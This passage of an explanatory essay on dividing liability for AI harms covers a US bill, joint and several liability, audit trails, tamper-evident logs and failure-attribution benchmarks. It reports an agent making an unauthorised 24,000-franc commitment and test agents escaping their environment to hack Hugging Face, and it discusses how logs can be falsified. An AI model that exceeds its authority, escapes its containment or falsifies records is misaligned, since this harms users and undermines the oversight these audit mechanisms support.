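Section 102 would make a deployer liable like a developer in only two situations. In the first, the deployer substantially modified the product in a way that changed its purpose, function or design and that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. In the second, the deployer intentionally misused the product and this caused the harm. Most developers of general-purpose models expect and encourage others to build products like a note-writing assistant on them, so the vendor would probably not be liable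 as a deployer, even if it had carelessly left out a dose check. A clinic that approved notes unread wouldn't be liable under this section either, since carelessness isn't intentional misuse.

However, the bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. The vendor designed and coded the assistant, which is arguably itself an AI system. If so, the vendor is also a developer and is liable for the missing dose check. The bill doesn't specify how two developers would share the loss. It overrides state law only where the two conflict, so state law might fill that gap, and ordinary malpractice claims against the clinic would probably survive.

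Section 201 would make a term in a developer's contract unenforceable if it waives a deployer's rights or "unreasonably limits liability". This would help a small vendor facing a contract it can't negotiate, but courts would have to decide which limits are unreasonable. It is also unclear whether the section covers an indemnity, which leaves the developer liable to the patient but makes the vendor repay the developer. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would expressly void such indemnities.

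### Jointly liable for a portion?

Under Section 302, if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be held liable in its place and can then try to recover the money from the developer. This protects the patient as joint and several liability does, except that it doesn't make the developer liable in the deployer's place. It would also give vendors a reason to avoid developers with no money or no presence in the United States.

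The section is confusing when both companies are at fault, because each may be held "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. A party that is jointly and severally liable normally owes the whole loss, while one that is only severally liable owes just its portion. Suppose the patient's loss is 1,000, of which the developer caused 700 and the vendor, which had substantially modified the model, caused 300. The patient can collect only 300 from the vendor if the phrase means several liability, but the full 1,000 if it means joint and several liability.

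A court could also combine the two by dividing the harm where possible, making each company pay for the part it alone caused and both liable for any part they caused together. An injury from one wrong dose usually couldn't be divided, so the patient could collect everything from either company.

The rest of the section doesn't settle the matter. It gives a deployer that stood in for the developer a right to recover the developer's portion, but gives a developer no similar right against a deployer. That suggests the drafters didn't expect a developer to pay for a deployer's portion. But the words "jointly and severally" would have no purpose if each company owed only its own share. The drafters could fix this by replacing the phrase with one rule or the other, since neither company can now tell how much it might have to pay.

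### Is it fair to minor contributors?

The standard objection to joint and several liability is that someone who was barely at fault may have to pay for the fault of others. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood*, a woman was hurt on a Disney go-kart ride when her fiancé drove into her. A jury found her 14 per cent at fault, her fiancé 85 per cent and Disney 1 per cent. In 1987, the Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86 per cent of her damages. Florida has since abolished joint and several liability in most cases.

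The usual defence of joint and several liability is that somebody has to bear the loss when one wrongdoer can't pay, and each of the others did something wrong that helped cause the whole injury. This is persuasive in the clinic case, where the patient did nothing wrong, but weaker in Disney's case, where the victim was more at fault than the company that paid her.

Heavy liability for small contributions can also drive useful suppliers away. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* warns that joint and several liability may overdeter parties that contributed only marginally to the harm. It reports that economists generally favour the rule when one party is well placed to monitor the others, such as a main contractor with subcontractors, and lean towards proportionate shares when the parties act independently. An AI supply chain contains both kinds of relationship. A large vendor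 can choose its developer, demand test results and check that the developer is insured, but the start-up that supplies the drug dictionary can't influence the vendor or the developer.

Some lawmakers have compromised by limiting joint and several liability. In Texas, a defendant generally has to be more than 50 per cent at fault before it owes the whole loss. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses such as medical bills but uses several liability for pain and suffering. Superfund allows early settlements with companies that sent little waste, and since 2002 it has largely exempted those that sent less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid material before April 2001.

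A fault threshold would be risky in the clinic case, because the developer, the vendor and the clinic might each be a third at fault, and then nobody would owe the whole loss. An exemption for very small contributors is safer, because the larger companies would still have to cover any shortfall. The exemption matters most for data sources. If fifty websites had published the wrong dose and the law held them all jointly and severally liable, the patient could demand 1,000 from a hobbyist whose Shapley share was 0.4. The EU Directive avoids this by not treating information as a product and by excluding free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects instead.

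## Can audit trails show who did what?

Under a negligence rule, the developer, the vendor and the clinic all take efficient care, but only if courts can see how much care each took, which they usually can't without a record. An audit trail is a time-stamped record of who or what did each step, which others can check later. In the clinic case, it could show whether the wrong dose came from the model or the vendor's template, and how long the clinician had the note open before approving it.

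### What to record

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a proposal for dividing liability for harm by AI agents, would have companies record prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and the state of the system. A tool call is a request from the model to another program, such as a drug database. For the clinic's assistant, a useful record would hold:

- the versions of the model and of the vendor's software, since either company can change its product without telling the clinic
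- the vendor's and the clinician's instructions
- any patient files or drug references the system looked up
- the model's own output, and the text that the vendor's software displayed
- the clinician's edits and approval, and how many notes the clinician had to approve in that hour
- any later changes to the note

If an audit trail recorded a clinician's approval but not the number of notes the clinician had to approve, it would identify the clinician and leave out the managers who set the pace.

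Companies are more likely to keep outputs than inputs, but investigators need both. Without the inputs, an agent that repeats a mistake it was given looks the same as one that made the mistake itself. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested whether a language model could identify the faulty agent in failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents pass work to one another. The model succeeded in 62 per cent of cases with the full record and in 51 per cent with only the agents' outputs. Its success rate at identifying the exact step that went wrong fell from 28 to 16 per cent.

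This is a bigger problem when the agents come from different companies. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, wants regulators to require a record of every handoff showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. Without that record, a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

### Detecting a changed or missing entry

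The company that keeps the log is often the one the patient would sue, so it has a reason to alter the log. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and changing a single character of the data produces a different hash. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If the company later changes "5 mg" to "0.5 mg" in entry 40, the new hash of entry 40 won't match the one stored in entry 41.

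The vendor could get around this by recalculating every fingerprint from entry 40 onwards. It therefore has to send its latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals, so that a rewritten chain no longer matches the outsider's copy. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, a log entirely under the operator's control may reveal tampering, but everyone still has to trust the operator.

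Hash chains cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a test with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. Misconduct is therefore easier to prove from a log than good conduct. One authenticated action outside the agent's permissions can prove a breach, but ruling one out requires independent records that would have revealed it.

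*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it and publish the receipt in encrypted form. For example, the vendor might claim that its software looks up every dose in an outside drug database. If the database issues a receipt for every lookup, a missing receipt suggests that the vendor skipped the check. But no outside service can issue a receipt showing that the clinician read the note.

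Signed records can also protect careful companies. *AUDITA* (2026) traces the idea back to PeerReview, a method for computer networks in which each machine signs its messages and others audit the logs. PeerReview's designers showed that a machine that had followed the rules could always be cleared of a false accusation.

Yao would deal with missing logs through the rules of evidence. If the company that controlled the logging has no proper record, a court could assume the record would have counted against the company, or make the company prove it was careful. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, courts similarly presume a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The penalty for a missing log has to be at least as severe as the penalty for a damaging one, or companies will prefer to have no log. Injured people also need a right to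 see the records. Sub-postmasters lacked that right when the Post Office didn't ask Fujitsu for the full Horizon data.

### The informativeness principle

Three years before his theorem about teams, Holmström studied a single worker whose employer can't see how hard they work. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), he derived the exact condition under which imperfect information about effort improves on a contract that depends only on the result. Economists call this the informativeness principle. As Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state it, a signal has value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the evidence is under different levels of effort. If x is the result and y is the extra signal, the ratio is

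P(x, y | careless) / P(x, y | careful)

If the ratio is the same for every y once x is known, y adds nothing.

Suppose the log shows, after an injury, that the clinician approved the note within five seconds. If 60 per cent of careless approvals but only 5 per cent of careful ones are that quick, a quick approval is twelve times as likely if the clinician was careless, which makes it imperfect but useful evidence. The clinician's login time is probably about as likely whether they were careful or careless, so a penalty based on it would punish people at random. A longer log is better only if the extra entries help distinguish careful people from careless ones.

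Audit trail evidence can also become less informative once people know how investigators use it. If clinicians learn that investigators look at how long a note was open, some will leave notes open while they do something else, and the likelihood ratio will fall.

Harris and Raviv (1979) found that there is nothing to gain from monitoring a single agent who doesn't mind risk, because making the agent bear the whole result is enough to motivate efficient effort. The three parties in the clinic example don't mind risk either, but a balanced rule can't make all three bear the full 1,000. A log is valuable to them because it allows a court to charge the full loss to a careless party and nothing to the careful ones.

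### How often does carelessness have to be proved?

The earlier negligence calculation assumed that courts always discover carelessness. Suppose instead that after an injury, the patient can prove a party's carelessness with probability q, and that a party found careless pays the whole loss. For now, assume that courts never find a careful party careless.

As before, the probability of harm is 0.20 − 0.01x if the developer takes x units of care and the other two comply. Including the cost of its care, the developer now expects to pay

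q(200 − 10x) + x²/2

Another unit of care saves the developer 10q and costs it x, so if it falls short of the standard, its cheapest choice is x = 10q. Its expected cost is then

200q − 100q² + 50q² = 200q − 50q²

Complying costs 50, with no damages to pay. The developer therefore does at least as well by complying when

200q − 50q² ≥ 50, or q² − 4q + 1 ≤ 0

This holds when q is at least 2 − √3, or about 0.27. Above that level, the developer would also comply if the others were careless, because their carelessness would make an injury more likely.

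The records therefore only need to let the patient prove carelessness in a little over a quarter of cases. Below that level, the developer takes much less care. At q = 0.20, the developer takes only two units of care and expects to pay 38, and the probability of harm rises from 10 to 18 per cent.

If courts sometimes find careful parties careless, the developer complies only at a higher value of q. When a court makes this mistake with probability w after an injury, the expected cost of complying is 50 + 100w, because the probability of harm is 10 per cent when everyone complies. The developer then complies when q is at least 2 − √(3 − 2w).

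| Chance that a court wrongly blames a careful party | Chance of proving carelessness needed for compliance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 33% | 47% |
| 50% | 59% |

If courts blame careful parties as often as careless ones, complying never costs a party less than not complying. This agrees with the informativeness principle, because blame is then no evidence of carelessness (the likelihood ratio is 1).

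Good records are also less effective against a company with little money, because a vendor worth only 300 can lose at most 300. If the other two parties comply, the patient would have to be able to prove the vendor's carelessness in about 89 per cent of cases before complying became the vendor's cheapest choice.

### Where did the agent leave its task?

Yao uses a case reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026 to show how a court could read a log. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

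Yao proposes finding the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorised, by asking four questions about the harmful step:

| Question | Davos case |
|---|---|
| Does the log contain a goal that a person set? | Yes, a speaking slot or meetings |
| Do recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? | Apparently, since a sponsor can expect access |
| Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions? | It went beyond the instructions, but the settings would matter too |
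| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes, a large financial commitment |

On this reading, the agent pursued Heyneman's goal by a means he hadn't approved. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, who chooses how to achieve the client's goal. The client is generally not liable if the contractor's methods are wrongful. Since an agent can't pay damages, Yao would place liability on the company that let it make commitments without limiting its spending or requiring it to ask for confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly let the agent make whatever contracts it chose.

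If the log showed no connection between the user's goal and the harmful step, Yao would treat the agent like an employee pursuing personal business. The user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

The clinic case belongs in another of Yao's categories, in which the AI gives advice and a person acts on it. A court would ask what the clinician could see. Most of the fault would lie with the clinician if they ignored a warning on the screen that the dose was unverified, but more of it would lie with whoever designed the screen if it presented a guess as though it came from the patient's file.

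The four questions help because they point a court to particular entries in the log, but the second is easy to interpret too broadly. Almost anything an agent does can be described as a means to its user's goal, and whether the user can be liable at all depends on the answer. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get into the habit of clicking through confirmation requests.

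### Can software find the mistake?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could trace a failure to the agent and step that caused it. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required searching the web or reading files. For each failure, three experts identified the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led the system to succeed.

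The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time. A different method was best at finding the exact step, and it was right 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for choosing a step at random. A model that read the whole log at once was better at finding the agent, while one that read it step by step was better at finding the step.

Newer methods do much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how information passed between the agents, picks out up to four suspicious steps, and uses a model to judge whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final answer through the handoffs, so that the model examines only the relevant steps in detail. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang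 and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on a language model's internal activity while that model processes the log.

| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 54% | 14% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When | 69% | 45% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, with the correct answers supplied | 70% | 46% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When | not reported | 42% |
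| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, with logs averaging 156 steps | 52% | 24% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When Pro, after training on similar cases | not reported | 91% |

The 91 per cent comes from a benchmark with deliberately planted errors, and the network had trained on other examples from the same benchmark. Someone investigating a new kind of accident would have no such examples to train a network on.

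High scores can also reflect how researchers label the failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always guessing the last step, without reading the log, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time in their data. Among only those failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the same guess did little better than chance.

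A tool that picks the right agent 70 per cent of the time might be accurate enough to encourage care, but it is a poor basis for a judgment against anyone. If it always names somebody, it will do so even when everyone was careful, and each of three careful parties might then be blamed a third of the time. According to the earlier table, each party would still comply if the tool caught a careless one at least 47 per cent of the time. But many of those it blamed would have done nothing wrong, and nobody has shown that these tools work as well on disputes between companies. It would be more sensible to use them to suggest where a human investigator should look first.

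### When Europe will require logs

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain regulated products. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the "provider" and the "deployer" to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. For the clinic's assistant, the vendor would be the provider and the clinic would be the deployer. These articles don't require the developer of the underlying general-purpose model to keep logs.

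The EU AI Act's logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the logging articles (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

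The duty would start in August 2028 if the clinic's assistant counted as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, but would probably never apply if it were an ordinary note-writing program. Even under the duty, a company could lawfully delete the log after six months, possibly long before the patient sued. In Germany, for example, an injured person usually has three years to sue.

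An American bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require providers of AI agents that do shopping and similar tasks to keep "real-time auditable records", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The bill is still before a Senate committee.

### Private data and too many records

A full log of the clinic's assistant would contain patients' diagnoses and everything clinicians typed about them, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. The clinic can keep the contents and give outsiders only the fingerprints. It should add a random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, because otherwise somebody could work out a short entry, such as a dose, by trying every possibility. Figuera's receipts are public, but only the agent's owner can decrypt them.

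The owner of an encrypted audit trail may be the party the patient wants to sue, so courts need the power to order the owner to decrypt the relevant entries. Recording how long each clinician spends on each note is also workplace surveillance, which is a good reason to let investigators see the record only after something has gone wrong.

Audit trails can contain more material than a person can easily review. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. A person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 days to read them all.

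Automated tools are also less reliable on long logs. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) found that, on the three benchmarks with the largest logs, accuracy fell as log length increased. In the longest third of one benchmark, the typical log was 3.4 megabytes, roughly the length of *War and Peace*.

Investigators rarely need to read the whole log, though. After an injury, they can start from the patient's note and trace it backwards. Luo and colleagues found that their tool was more accurate when given only the relevant steps, selected and organised in this way, than when given the complete record. Investigators can also use logs to find patterns across many cases. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods often misidentified the agent responsible for a single failure, but correctly identified which agent caused the most failures overall. A vendor could use this to decide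 which part of its product to fix, even if it can't tell who caused a particular injury.

### Who should have acted?

A log records actions, so it can miss negligence, which is often a failure to act. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs of customer-service agents to look for an action that had made success impossible. They found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing the job. The wrong dose in the clinic case is similar, because three parties each failed to make a check, and the log has no entries for those omissions.

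Even people who agree on what happened may disagree about where the mistake was. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to mark the faulty steps in 289 logs. The experts differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, partly because they disagreed about what the agents should have done. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept it writing code first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation".

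The companies can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance who must make each check, which Rydon failed to do at Grenfell. If the vendor's contract requires it to compare every dose with a drug database, a log with no lookup is evidence that the vendor breached the contract. Without such an agreement, the vendor could point to the same log and argue that checking the dose was the clinician's job.
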